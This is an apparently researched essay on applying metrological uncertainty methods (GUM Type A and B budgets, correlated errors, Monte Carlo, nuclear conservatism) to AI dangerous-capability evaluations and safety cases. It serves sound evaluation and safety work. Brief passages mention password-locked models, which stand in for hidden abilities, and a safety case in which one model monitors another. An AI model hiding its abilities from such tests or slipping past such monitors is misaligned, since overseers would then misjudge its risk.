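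A developer could find out which scale works by measuring the gap on several models and task sets, then predicting each gap from the others. The typical prediction error would estimate the uncertainty in using a gap measured on other models or tasks, which the developer needs before turning that gap into a safety margin. The published studies are too few and too different for this. METR's gap is in percentage points of success on agent tasks from 2023 and 2024, ARC Prize's is in points on a scale of efficiency at puzzle games, and AISI's largest is a sevenfold change in the length of a cyber task.

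## How can random and systematic errors be combined?

A developer who has chosen a figure for the elicitation gap still has to combine the uncertainty in that figure with the random error of the test. Suppose the correction is eight percentage points and could easily be wrong by five, while the limited number of tasks gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The safety case needs one statement of uncertainty, but the 3.5 is calculated from the test results, while the 5 is partly a judgement about how well other people could get the model to perform.

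Laboratories used to combine random and systematic errors in incompatible ways. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures asked for a common method. Twenty-one national laboratories answered a questionnaire, and JCGM reports that almost all of them wanted an agreed procedure but disagreed on what it should be. The GUM is based on a short recommendation that a working group wrote in 1980. An evaluator who follows the GUM expresses every uncertainty as a standard deviation, whatever its origin, and combines them with the ordinary rule for adding variances.

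### From a measurement model to an interval

The evaluator begins with a measurement model, an equation that relates the measurand to everything that noticeably affects the result:

Y = g(X₁, X₂, …, X_N)

Y is the measurand and each X is an input, such as a score or a correction. For a capability test, a simple model is

true success rate = measured rate + elicitation correction + scoring correction

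Next, the evaluator corrects for known systematic effects. If a weak scaffold lowers the model's score by about eight points, the evaluator adds eight points back. The correction will not be exactly right, but the remaining error should have an expected value of zero. JCGM advises against widening the interval instead of correcting the score, except in very special circumstances. Measures of uncertainty are not meant to cover blunders in recording or analysing data.

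Every input, including every correction, then needs a standard uncertainty, and there are two ways to find one. A Type A evaluation uses repeated observations. For an average of n independent observations it is their standard deviation divided by √n, and Miller's standard error for a benchmark score is a Type A uncertainty too. A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as earlier measurements, a manufacturer's specification or general experience. The evaluator states a belief about the size of the error and converts it into a standard deviation. JCGM gives conversions for several common cases, where a is half the width of the stated range:

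| What the evaluator believes about the error | Standard uncertainty | If a is 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance that it lies within ±a (normal distribution) | 1.48a | 8.9 |
| Two chances in three that it lies within ±a (normal distribution) | a | 6.0 |
| Certainly within ±a, with every value equally likely | a/√3 | 3.5 |
| Certainly within ±a, with values near the middle more likely (triangular distribution) | a/√6 | 2.4 |

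Type A and Type B describe how the evaluator estimated the uncertainty, not whether the error is random or systematic. A lenient grader causes a systematic error, but if experts regrade a sample of answers to correct for it, the uncertainty of the correction is Type A because it comes from repeated observations. An evaluator who can do only one run might estimate the run-to-run variation from experience with a similar model, which is a Type B evaluation of a random error.

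The evaluator now propagates the uncertainties through the model. If the errors in the inputs are independent,

u_c² = (c₁u₁)² + (c₂u₂)² + … + (c_N u_N)²

Here u_c is the combined standard uncertainty, and u₁, u₂, … are the standard uncertainties of the inputs. Each c is a sensitivity coefficient, which is how much the result changes per unit change in that input (mathematically, the partial derivative of g with respect to the input). In the simple model above, every coefficient is 1. The evaluator must count each effect only once. For example, if a scaffold crashes at random, the crashes already contribute to the spread between runs, so the evaluator should not add another component for that contribution.

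Finally, the evaluator can multiply u_c by a coverage factor, k, to get an interval that probably contains the true value. If the result is roughly normally distributed, a k of 2 gives about 95% probability and a k of 3 about 99%. An inability argument needs only an upper bound, and a k of 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% bound. JCGM asks evaluators to always state k, so that others can recover the standard uncertainty and use it in their own calculations.

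### What more data can and cannot reduce

An annex to the GUM derives the uncertainty of an average when all the observations share the same faults. Suppose an instrument gives n independent readings, q₁ to q_n, and the corrected value of each is

w = α + βq

The offset α and the scale factor β are the same for every reading. The evaluator has a best estimate of each, with standard uncertainties u(α) and u(β). If q̄ is the average reading, the average corrected value is α + βq̄.

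The sensitivity coefficients follow from this expression. Raising α by one unit raises the average by one unit. Raising β by one unit raises it by q̄, and raising a single reading by one unit raises it by β/n. Let v be the variance of a single reading. The n readings together contribute n × (β/n)² × v, which simplifies to β²v/n. The combined variance is therefore

u_c² = u²(α) + q̄²u²(β) + β²v/n

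Only the last term contains n, so it shrinks towards zero as readings accumulate while the first two terms stay the same. People traditionally call the last term random and the first two systematic.

The equation for imperfect graders, in which s and f are the shares of correct and wrong answers that the grader accepts, has the same form when rearranged:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

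In the earlier example, with s at 90% and f at 10%, the scale factor is 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the offset is −12.5 points. The correction therefore multiplies the random error by 1.25, so a standard error of 4 points in the observed rate becomes 5 points in the corrected rate.

Here the errors in the offset and the scale factor are related, because both depend on f. The evaluator can avoid this problem by treating s and f as the inputs. The sensitivity coefficients then show that f deserves more attention. A one-point error in f moves the result by one point, but a one-point error in s moves it by a quarter of a point, since most of the model's answers are wrong. If the uncertainties of s and f are 3 points each, the combined uncertainty is √(5² + 3² + 0.75²), or 5.9 points. Unlimited runs of the model would reduce it to 3.1 points. To reduce it further, the evaluator would have to pay experts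 to regrade more answers, especially wrong ones.

### Why the same rule covers both kinds of error

According to JCGM, the variance of something that fluctuates can be added to the variance of something that stays constant, because no source of uncertainty is inherently random or systematic. The label depends on how someone uses the quantity.

Within one evaluation, every attempt uses the same scaffold, so the scaffold's effect on the score is systematic. If a regulator collects results for the same model from 20 teams, each with its own scaffold, the effect varies between results, and the regulator can treat it as random and average over it. But averaging removes only the differences between scaffolds. If all 20 are worse than what an attacker could build, the average score is also too low, and the regulator still needs to correct for the typical shortfall.

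Barlow's *Systematic Errors* gives the example of an experimenter who uses a resistor with a nominal value of 100 ohms, give or take 10. If its actual value is 106 ohms, it stays at 106 in every measurement. But the resistor came from a drawer of resistors with different values, and the spread of those values gives a standard deviation for the one the experimenter used. In the same way, a team's scaffold is one draw from all the scaffolds that competent teams might have built.

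A systematic error can be combined with random errors even if it was not drawn at random from a population. JCGM gives the example of a laboratory whose procedure relies on a long mathematical series but omits the later terms because nobody knows them exactly. The omission shifts every result by the same unknown amount, so repeating the measurement does not reveal it. However, the knowledge that led the laboratory to suspect the offset also gives some idea of its possible size. The laboratory can express that knowledge as a probability distribution and add its variance to the others. The calculation still leaves out any offset that nobody suspects.

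### A worked budget

An uncertainty budget is a table of all the inputs and their uncertainties. In this invented example, a developer runs a model five times on each of 100 tasks, and it succeeds on 30% of attempts. With a within-task correlation of 0.5, the standard uncertainty from the limited number of tasks and attempts is about 3.5 points. From comparisons on earlier models, the developer estimates that a capable attacker would add 8 points to the success rate, with about a two-in-three chance that the true increase is between 3 and 13 points. Experts regrade a sample of answers and find that the grader is slightly too lenient, so the success rate needs a correction of −1 point.

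| Input | Value | Standard uncertainty | Evaluation | Share of combined variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured success rate | 30% | 3.5 points | Type A | 31% |
| Elicitation correction | +8 points | 5 points | Type B | 63% |
| Scoring correction | −1 point | 1.5 points | Type A | 6% |
| Result | 37% | 6.3 points | | 100% |

The estimate is 30 + 8 − 1, or 37%. The combined uncertainty is √(3.5² + 5² + 1.5²), or 6.3 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 37 + 1.645 × 6.3, or about 47%. A developer who ignored both corrections and their uncertainties would report a bound of 36%, which is below the best estimate of the true rate.

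The budget also shows where further work would help. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the random uncertainty, but it reduces the combined uncertainty only from 6.3 points to 5.5, and the upper bound from 47% to 46%. Even with unlimited tasks, the combined uncertainty would be 5.2 points. If the developer instead spent the money on elicitation experiments and halved the uncertainty of the elicitation correction, the combined uncertainty would fall to 4.6 points and the upper bound to between 44% and 45%, provided the correction itself stayed at 8. Evaluators often prefer to add tasks because they can easily calculate the benefit in advance, whereas they can't be sure that a month of elicitation experiments will halve the correction's uncertainty.

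### Checks are not uncertainties

Barlow, a particle physicist, says the standard formula for combining errors also applies to systematic errors, as long as physicists remember the correlation terms. He objects to what they put into the formula, because he thinks they confuse a systematic effect, the uncertainty in that effect, and the mistake of neglecting it.

He explains the difference with a steel ruler that was calibrated at 15°C and then used in a warmer room. If the experimenter knows both temperatures and how much steel expands, a correction removes the effect entirely. If the experimenter knows the room temperature only to within a few degrees, the correction is uncertain, and that uncertainty belongs in the budget. An experimenter who never thinks about expansion has made a mistake, which statistics may help to detect but cannot show how to correct.

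The confusion does the most damage when researchers check their work. In Barlow's caricature of the usual practice, a student alters the analysis in arbitrary ways, notes how far each change moves the result, and reports the square root of the sum of the squared shifts as the systematic error. Anyone who objects is told that the figure is "conservative". The reported error therefore grows with the number of checks. In the invented budget, nine harmless checks that each moved the score by two points would add a component of six points, nearly as large as the whole combined uncertainty. Barlow's rule is that researchers should do nothing if a check passes.

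A change to the test setup can be either a check or an evaluation of uncertainty, depending on why the evaluator made it. An evaluator who varies the token limit over the range attackers could afford is estimating the effect of something uncertain, so the result belongs in the uncertainty budget. An evaluator who shuffles the task order to make sure the software works is only running a check.

To decide whether a check has passed, the evaluator needs to know how large a difference chance could produce. Two analyses of the same data should agree much more closely than two separate experiments. When the second analysis uses only a subset of the data, Barlow shows that

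variance of the difference = variance for the subset − variance for the full data

Suppose the developer in the example rescores the model on the 50 tasks that were never public. The standard uncertainty is 3.5 points for all 100 tasks and about 4.9 for the 50, so the difference should have a standard deviation of about 3.5. A drop of 7 points would be two standard deviations and worth investigating. Somebody who treated the two scores as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 6.1, and might dismiss the same drop as noise. (With 20 such checks, one difference of two standard deviations is what chance would produce anyway.)

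When a check fails, Barlow wants the researcher to look for the cause, first in the check and then in the analysis. Adding the discrepancy to the systematic error is a last resort and almost certainly wrong. He imagines an instrument whose true response is y = x + 0.3x². A physicist fits a straight line to readings between 0 and 1 and gets a slope of 1.3. Fitting the two halves separately gives slopes of 1.15 and 1.45, so the physicist adds an uncertainty of 0.15 to the slope. This is too large between 0 and 1, where the line already fits well, and far too small at x = 5. There the line gives about 6.5 with an added uncertainty of 0.75, but the true value is 12.5.

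An evaluator who extrapolates a time horizon beyond the longest task in the suite runs the same risk. The difference between curves within the range of the data is weak evidence of how wrong they all are outside it.

### Probability for a quantity that never varies

Some statisticians have a more basic objection to the budget. On the frequentist view, a probability is the long-run share of repetitions in which something happens. An elicitation gap is fixed for a given model and attacker, and repeating the evaluation reproduces it. On this view, it therefore makes no sense to say that the gap has a two-in-three chance of lying between 3 and 13 points.

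JCGM instead treats probability as a degree of belief, a view that is also long-established. For example, a person gives an event a probability of 50% if they would be equally happy to bet a small sum on it or against it. On this view, a fixed but unknown quantity can have a probability distribution, because the distribution describes what someone knows about the quantity and doesn't imply that the quantity varies.

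Barlow takes a middle position. A frequentist can often find something that repeats, such as the experiment that calibrated the instrument or the choice of a resistor from the drawer. For other errors, Barlow sees no way to do this. For example, physicists sometimes rely on a theoretical calculation that leaves out small terms, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same slightly wrong answer. They can guess the size of the error, but the guess is a degree of belief. Barlow excuses this when the error is a small part of the total, as it usually is in physics.

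That justification doesn't apply to the worked budget, where the elicitation correction supplies 63% of the variance. The developer can base part of the correction on gaps measured in earlier models, but no set of past cases represents the methods that attackers have yet to invent. JCGM recognises a similar problem in physical measurement and calls the uncertainty of the measurement method perhaps the hardest component to evaluate. Other methods, some still unknown, would probably give different but equally valid results, and existing knowledge of the world is often the only guide for evaluating this uncertainty.

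The frequentist objection therefore does not invalidate the calculation, but it changes what a safety case may claim about the result. The method behind a purely statistical 95% bound is guaranteed to be right at least 95% of the time if its assumptions hold. The 47% in the example has no such guarantee because it depends on the developer's beliefs about elicitation as well as the data, and a reader with different beliefs should calculate a different bound. JCGM makes this distinction by reserving the term "confidence interval" for cases where every component comes from a Type A evaluation.

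### Judgements that decide the answer

If the result depends on the developer's beliefs, a developer who wants to release a model could choose beliefs that favour release. JCGM defends Type B evaluation on the grounds that statistics from small samples are often no better. With ten observations, the calculated standard uncertainty is itself uncertain by about 24%, and with three observations by 52%. A developer who has measured the elicitation gap on three earlier models therefore has only a rough idea of how much it varies, and the judgement of experienced evaluators might be at least as reliable.

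Judgement can be as good as a small sample and still not be good enough. JCGM says it is prudent to collect more data when a component based only on assumed limits contributes significantly to the total uncertainty.

Choices that seem neutral can also affect the result. Barlow describes an experiment that counts rare events to put an upper limit on their rate. The physicist can write the count as the rate times a sensitivity, or the rate as the count times a correction factor, and the two equations are equivalent. But the answer depends on whether the physicist assigns a normal distribution with a 10% uncertainty to the sensitivity or to the factor. For three observed events and a supposed rate of five, the probability of seeing three or fewer is 27.2% if the distribution is assigned to the sensitivity and 26.6% if it is assigned to the factor. The difference is small because the uncertainty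 is small. Barlow concludes that anyone who uses such distributions must try several and check whether the result stays about the same.

### Components that share a cause

The simple formula for u_c assumes that an error in one input is unrelated to errors in the others. When two inputs are correlated, the evaluator adds a term for the pair:

2 × r × (c₁u₁) × (c₂u₂)

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1. JCGM gives an example with ten 1,000-ohm resistors connected in series. A laboratory has calibrated all ten against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohms. If the standard is slightly wrong, all ten values are wrong in the same direction, so the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. The formula for independent errors would give 0.32 ohms.

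A developer who tests ten kinds of cyberattack with the same scaffold has the same problem as the laboratory. Suppose each score has an elicitation uncertainty of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the average would have an uncertainty of 1.6 points, but if they all come from the scaffold's failure to manage long tasks, the uncertainty is still 5 points. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), a newer introduction to the method, warns that leaving out such dependencies without justification can lead to wrong decisions.

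Correlation matters less in the worked budget. Stronger scaffolds might produce unusual solutions that automatic tests wrongly reject, which would make both corrections too low. A correlation of 0.5 between the corrections would raise the combined uncertainty from 6.3 points to 6.9 and the upper bound from 47% to 48%. Where possible, JCGM prefers to remove the correlation by making its cause a separate input, as with the grader's rates s and f. The developer with ten cyber tests could add one input for the scaffold's effect on all of them and ten smaller inputs for effects specific to each test.

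### Quantities with a limit on one side

The budget also treats the elicitation gap as a normal distribution around 8 points, which gives it about a 5% chance of being below zero. But the gap cannot be negative, since an attacker could always copy the evaluators' method. Similarly, a chemist who adds a reagent until an indicator changes colour always adds slightly too much. JCGM tells the chemist to assume a distribution for the excess that starts at zero, correct the result by the distribution's average, and include its standard deviation in the budget.

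This gives a sound correction and standard uncertainty, but the coverage factor of 1.645 no longer applies, because it assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetrical. Evaluators can use the Monte Carlo method to propagate whole distributions. A computer draws a value for each input from that input's distribution, puts the values into the measurement model and records the result. After many thousands of rounds, the results form a distribution, and the 95% upper bound is the value that 95% of them fall below. *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (Piano, 2026) recommends the method for complex or nonlinear models.

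It also makes Barlow's advice to try several distributions easy to follow. Each of the three below has an average gap of 8 points, and the rest of the budget stays the same.

| Assumed distribution of the elicitation gap | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 16 points equally likely | 47% |
| Right half of a normal curve that peaks at zero | 50% |
| Exponential, with a longer tail | 54% |

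The estimate is 37% in all three cases, but the bounds differ by seven points, more than the developer could remove by testing any number of extra tasks. The distributions differ mainly in the probability they assign to a very large gap, and elicitation experiments provide the least evidence about that part of the distribution. A safety case that gave only one of these bounds would not show how much the bound depends on the choice of distribution.

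For scores near zero, the measurement model can matter more than any of the distributions. The model that scored 2% ended at either 10% or 2.8%, depending on whether the developer added eight points or multiplied the odds. If the 2% comes from one attempt at each of 100 tasks and the eight points have an uncertainty of 5 points, adding them gives an interval with a k of 2 that starts just below zero, which is impossible for a success rate. Correcting the odds avoids impossible values but may still be the wrong method. Reporting both results and saying that nobody yet knows which applies would be clearer than having the computer choose between the methods at random in each round. The random choice would produce two clusters of results, with an average of about 6% that neither method supports.

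### Metrology for machine learning

Metrologists have begun to extend the GUM to machine learning, though mostly for a different purpose. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) studies models that sort things into categories, such as types of land in satellite images or medical diagnoses. The GUM does not explain how to state the uncertainty of a category, because a category is not a quantity. The paper proposes giving a probability for each category and summarising those probabilities. A doctor could use this framework to judge how far to trust one diagnosis. A safety case instead needs the uncertainty of a model's success rate across many tasks, and the GUM's formulas already cover this because a success rate is a quantity.

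The harder part is meeting the assumptions behind those formulas. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology" and produces results that nobody can compare. He says AI is difficult to measure because capability is only loosely defined, evaluators have to infer it from indirect signs, it changes with context, and the systems themselves change over time. He outlines a programme for developing a theory of measurement that would draw on metrology and psychometrics, but leaves most of the work to be done.

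Evaluators have so far had the most success applying the Type A part of the GUM. The error bars that Miller and the NIST researchers recommend are Type A uncertainties, and METR's correction for noise in human task times addresses a known systematic effect. Evaluators have made less progress with reference standards. JCGM describes measurement as a comparison with a standard, and a laboratory can test its scales with a weight of known mass. The nearest equivalent in AI is a password-locked model, which can't calibrate a test of abilities that nobody has yet elicited.

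Metrologists also send the same object to several laboratories and compare the results, which JCGM recommends for judging a method's uncertainty and finding unrecognised systematic effects. AI developers could similarly give several teams access to one model and ask each to elicit its best performance without seeing the others' scaffolds. The spread between the teams' results would provide a Type A estimate for part of the elicitation uncertainty, which is estimated by judgement alone in the worked budget. This estimate would probably be too small, because the teams would have read the same papers and would tend to miss the same techniques.

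## Should stated uncertainty be realistic or deliberately large?

A developer who suspects that a calculated uncertainty is too small could enlarge it. According to JCGM, older methods called for a "safe" uncertainty, one that must never be too small, and laboratories often made it deliberately large because uncertainty is hard to evaluate. They also kept random and systematic errors separate, and often chose a rule for combining them that would keep the total from being too small. The GUM replaced this practice and requires the best estimate of the quantity and the best evaluation of that estimate's uncertainty.

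One reason is that usually nobody knows whether it is safer to understate or overstate the uncertainty. A laboratory that calibrates a thermometer doesn't know how its customers will use it. If the laboratory understates the uncertainty, they may trust the readings too much, sometimes with disastrous results. If it overstates the uncertainty, they may buy a more expensive instrument than they need, throw away good products, or switch to another laboratory.

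The other reason is that inflated figures do not combine properly. The rule for adding variances requires standard deviations, and JCGM warns against using a "maximum error bound", the largest error anyone can conceive of, in its place. Suppose three independent errors are each equally likely to take any value within 6 points of zero, and never fall outside that range. Using 6 for each error in the formula gives √(6² + 6² + 6²), or 10.4 points. This is not a maximum bound, because the total error will exceed 10.4 points in size about 8% of the time. It is also not the standard deviation of the total, which is 6.0. This matters to a developer who takes an elicitation gap from someone else's study and has to include its uncertainty in a new uncertainty budget.

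JCGM allows extra caution through the coverage factor, but only after a realistic evaluation of the uncertainty. People who use a result may choose a factor that suits their needs, and an institution may routinely apply one for a particular class of users.

### When the dangerous direction is known

Unlike a measurement laboratory, a developer making an inability argument knows how its estimate will be used. Underestimating the model's capability could lead to the release of a dangerous model, while overestimating it wastes money and time. The argument that nobody knows which direction of error is safe therefore fails when a single upper bound is compared with a single danger threshold.

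The argument regains some strength when people also use the stated uncertainty for another purpose, such as comparing two models. Suppose the developer's previous model had a corrected success rate of 20% and the new one has 37%, each with a standard uncertainty of 6.3 points. If the errors are independent, the rise of 17 points is 1.9 standard deviations, which is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Had the developer inflated both uncertainties to 10 points, the upper bound on the new model's capability would be more cautious, but the same rise would be only 1.2 standard deviations, and the developer could report no significant increase in capability.

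The safe direction can also reverse within one calculation. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. This rules out an inability argument, but the developer still has to estimate how much harm the model adds:

added risk = risk with the model − risk without it

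If 3% of novices' attempts would succeed with the model and 1% without it, the model adds 2 percentage points. An evaluator who habitually rounds risks up might enter 2% for the success rate without the model, which would halve the estimated harm. A cautious estimate has to use a high value for the success rate with the model and a low value for the rate without it.

### Reasons to err on the high side

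Wrongly clearing a model that can help attack a power grid could lead to deaths, whereas wrongly holding back a harmless one loses revenue and deprives people of a useful tool. This difference is a good reason to demand more than 95% confidence, but not to inflate the stated uncertainty. The worked budget in the previous section had an estimate of 37% and a combined uncertainty of 6.3 points. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% moves its one-sided upper bound from 47% to 52%. A developer who instead inflates the uncertainty to 10 points gets a 95% bound of 53%, about the same. But if a regulator doesn't know about the inflation and asks for 99% confidence, the bound rises to 60%, because the developer and the regulator have both allowed for the same risk.

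Poorly known systematic errors provide a better argument for deliberately large uncertainty. An uncertainty budget includes only the errors that somebody suspects, so it tends to be too small. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol did not account for the choice of scoring rule, and a different rule gave over 270 hours. AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14 when it raised the token budget. But if stated ranges keep turning out too narrow, the best evaluation of the uncertainty is wider than the one evaluators have been calculating. Widening it would then be realistic, and JCGM's own rule would require it. Evaluators only need to consider deliberately overstating uncertainty when they have no record to show how much wider the range should be.

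Developers also have an interest in low estimates, and the elicitation correction, the largest source of uncertainty in the worked budget, rests partly on their judgement. A regulator could respond with a cautious default, such as a 15-point correction for any developer who has not measured the elicitation gap. This would put developers who have not measured it at a disadvantage and give them a reason to run the elicitation experiments.

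A fixed default of this kind seems useful. A general instruction to "be conservative" is less useful because the developer still decides how conservative to be, and nobody can check that decision afterwards. Realistic bounds can be checked against their expected failure rate. Over 20 evaluations, 95% bounds should fail about once. If a developer's bounds were honest and independent, the chance that later work would show five or more of the 20 to be too low is about 1 in 400. If the developer inflates the bounds by an unstated amount, there is no known failure rate to check them against. The check is slow, though, and depends on somebody later eliciting the ability that the first evaluation missed.

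### How cautious choices add up

Caution is hardest to track when several people each add a little. In the worked budget, the standard uncertainties are 3.5 points for the limited number of tasks and attempts, 5 for elicitation and 1.5 for scoring. If three teams handle these separately and each adds its own one-sided 95% allowance, the allowances of 5.8, 8.2 and 2.5 points together raise the estimate from 37% to 53%.

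Each team asked for 95% confidence, but adding their allowances gives a bound with more than 95%. The total allowance is 1.645 × (3.5 + 5 + 1.5), or 16.5 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, their combined standard deviation is 6.3 points, so the allowance is 2.6 standard deviations and the true rate would lie below 53% with a probability of 99.6%. The 53% figure is a 95% bound only if the three errors are perfectly correlated, in which case their standard deviations add up to 10 points.

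| How the developer allows for the errors | Allowance | Upper bound | Confidence if errors are independent and normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine all three, then take a 95% bound | 10.3 points | 47% | 95% |
| Add separate 95% allowances for the two largest | 14.0 points | 51% | 98.7% |
| Add separate 95% allowances for all three | 16.5 points | 53% | 99.6% |

The effect grows with the number of components. If ten teams each add a 95% allowance, and their errors are equal and independent, the allowances add up to 5.2 standard deviations of the total error. The chance of exceeding the combined bound is then about one in ten million, although each team accepted a 5% chance of exceeding its own.

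The problem is even worse when the inputs are multiplied, as they are in most risk models. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the UK nuclear industry, gives the example of an airborne release of radioactive material. The analyst multiplies the amount of material, the fraction that escapes and a factor for how much the filters let through. If each value is ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the three quantities are independent and log-normally distributed (their logarithms are normally distributed), that the best estimates are medians, and that each tenfold value is a 95% bound. The correct 95% bound on the dose is then only about 54 (10^√3) times the best estimate.

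For such calculations, Safety Case Forum suggests using cautious values, at roughly the 95th percentile, for about two inputs and averages for all the others. The aim is a result that is conservative overall, even if some elements are not.

Clymer and colleagues show how conservative choices accumulate in an AI safety case. Their hypothetical developer pays a red team that is more competent on average than the novices it represents, and gives it at least the same resources. The tested safeguards must conservatively represent the real ones. The developer must also make conservative estimates of the cost of getting round account bans and of the risk model's parameters. That model makes six simplifying assumptions, some of them false, but Clymer and colleagues think the developer can make them conservative. Finally, the developer simulates a worst case in which the safeguards suddenly stop working.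 Each choice is defensible, but nobody has calculated how likely the resulting bound is to hold. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

### False alarms and lost comparisons

Clymer and colleagues present conservative choices as one way to deal with this uncertainty, but warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening AI companies unnecessarily. They leave it to future work to make evaluations reliable without making them highly conservative.

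The nuclear industry has had false alarms of this kind. Safety Case Forum's guide describes a site where analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep people out whenever fuel was present. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The interlock was working, but the fuel gave off too little radiation to trip it or to be a concern. According to the guide, events like this can bring the whole safety case process into disrepute. An AI developer whose evaluations repeatedly flagged harmless models would likewise struggle to persuade its staff to take the next warning seriously.

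Excessive caution can also move the risk elsewhere, which is why Safety Case Forum calls over-conservatism, like its opposite, "the enemy of safety". An exaggerated estimate of accident risk may lead to extra inspections, which expose maintenance workers to radiation. In another case, planners called for a robot to move radioactive packages to a more secure store because they had based the plan on the dose rate of the worst package. A review of all the packages found that workers could safely move them by hand, so the packages reached the secure store much sooner. A false alarm about a model's hacking ability could similarly keep it from people who would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

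Readers cannot compare results that contain different amounts of hidden caution. Suppose the developer in the worked budget publishes only the 53%, while a second developer has an estimate of 40%, an uncertainty of 6 points and a properly combined bound of 50%. Readers would conclude that the first model might be more capable. When both bounds are properly combined, the first model's is 47% and the second's is 50%, which reverses the order.

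Better measurement would make much of the dispute less important. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a list of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) call for methods of quantitative risk assessment that reduce uncertainty and so the need for large safety margins, which they describe as an important open area. In the worked budget, halving the uncertainty of the elicitation correction would cut the combined allowance from 10.3 points to 7.5, and the total of the three separate allowances from 16.5 to 12.3. The gap between the realistic bound and the stacked one would shrink from about 6 points to less than 5.

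### What nuclear safety analysis permits

Nuclear engineers have argued for decades about how conservative safety analysis should be, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now accepts several approaches. Its *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers calculations of how a plant would respond to a given fault, such as a broken coolant pipe. It lists four options, which differ in which parts of the calculation are deliberately cautious.

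| Option | Computer model | Which safety systems work | Starting conditions | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Conservative | Conservative | Conservative | Rare, except where knowledge is limited |
| Combined | Best estimate | Conservative | Conservative | Common for accidents the plant must withstand |
| Best estimate plus uncertainty | Best estimate | Conservative | Best estimate, some unfavourable | Accepted for some of those accidents |
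| Realistic | Best estimate | Best estimate | Best estimate | Other purposes, such as testing control systems |

The fully conservative option came first. D’Auria (2010), in *IAEA SSG-2 Deterministic Safety Analysis for NPP*, attributes this mostly to limited computers and a lack of data, and notes that many countries moved towards best estimates as experiments and software improved.

Best estimate plus uncertainty follows the same logic as the GUM. Engineers identify the important uncertain inputs, give each a range and a probability distribution, and run the computer model many times with different values. The IAEA says regulators typically require 95% confidence that at least 95% of the results meet the safety limit. This resembles the test for a capability that never appears. Fifty-nine randomly chosen runs without a breach meet the requirement, because if 5% of runs breached the limit,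 the chance of seeing no breach in 59 would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

The approach keeps some deliberate caution, because analysts usually still assume that some safety systems are unavailable. The IAEA classes it as conservative overall. But analysts do not have to assume that every input takes its worst value at once, which is very unlikely.

The IAEA also lists technical problems with the older approach. Two cautious assumptions can cancel each other out, and an assumption that is cautious at the start of an accident may not be cautious later. A conservative model may predict events in the wrong order or hide an important effect. A single set of cautious inputs may not be cautious for every safety limit. The agency therefore advises analysts to vary their assumptions and to check particularly important results against a best estimate with quantified uncertainties.

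AI evaluators could have the same problem. Suppose a safety case relies on one model to monitor another, and the developer, to be safe, assumes that both are more capable than their scores suggest. This assumption is cautious about the monitored model but optimistic about the monitor, so the two effects may cancel out.

The comparison with nuclear power has limits, since nuclear engineers can check their computer models against test rigs and records from operating plants. AI developers have good data on random error and on some scoring errors, but very little on what attackers will eventually get out of a model. But nuclear analysts often mix the second and third options, using best estimates where they have extensive data and cautious values where data are scarce. An AI developer could do the same.

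### A realistic estimate with a separate margin

One compromise is to evaluate the uncertainty realistically and then add a separately stated margin. The developer in the worked budget could report an estimate of 37%, a standard uncertainty of 6.3 points, a 95% upper bound of 47%, and a further margin of 6 points for unidentified systematic errors. The total is 53%, the same as the stacked bound, but the reader can see that the 6 points are a choice and can remove them, enlarge them or ask for the reasons. The size of the margin should depend on the threshold and the consequences of being wrong.

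Stating a margin also makes it harder to use the same caution to excuse several problems. Safety Case Forum notes that people sometimes cite one conservative assumption in response to each new problem, until the problems outweigh the caution and the case becomes optimistic. For example, a developer might answer every new bug with "our estimate was conservative anyway." With a stated margin of 6 points, a bug that turns out to be worth 4 points leaves 2. The guide recommends stating every conservative and optimistic assumption openly, and replacing unquantified caution with a larger quantified margin where possible.

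The compromise assumes that a realistic uncertainty exists, and a critic can reasonably say that none does for methods attackers have yet to invent. In the previous section, three plausible distributions for the elicitation gap gave upper bounds of 47%, 50% and 54%, with little evidence to choose between them. Calling any of these the best evaluation would present a guess as a measurement, and adding a visible margin would not fix that.

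JCGM would answer that a distribution only has to express the available knowledge, so thin evidence does not make it invalid. This rule is sound for recording uncertainty consistently, but it is less convincing as a basis for releasing a model, because two developers with the same thin evidence could both follow it, adopt different distributions and reach opposite decisions.

Nuclear guidance more readily allows analysts to do without distributions. IAEA tells analysts who cannot specify one to use a conservative value from the range instead. Safety Case Forum describes a store of old waste drums with few records. The contents were thought to be uranium, but a monitor indicated plutonium, which is roughly a million times more harmful per gram if it gets into the body. The monitor was known to be unreliable at distinguishing the two. One drum had leaked, and a sample from it contained uranium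 and no plutonium, although the monitor had indicated plutonium for that drum too. The guide accepts uranium as a reasonable assumption for that drum. For the others, which staff could not easily sample, it says that assuming plutonium is probably the only justifiable course, even though the reading may well be false.

The analysts knew what the bad case was for the drums, but an evaluator who wants a conservative elicitation gap has no comparable figure. The only gap certain to be large enough would put the model's true success rate at 100%, and then no inability argument could succeed. Choosing a smaller gap, such as 15 or 25 points, requires judging which gaps are credible, which the critic said nobody could do. Missing knowledge therefore undermines the conservative figure as well as the realistic one.

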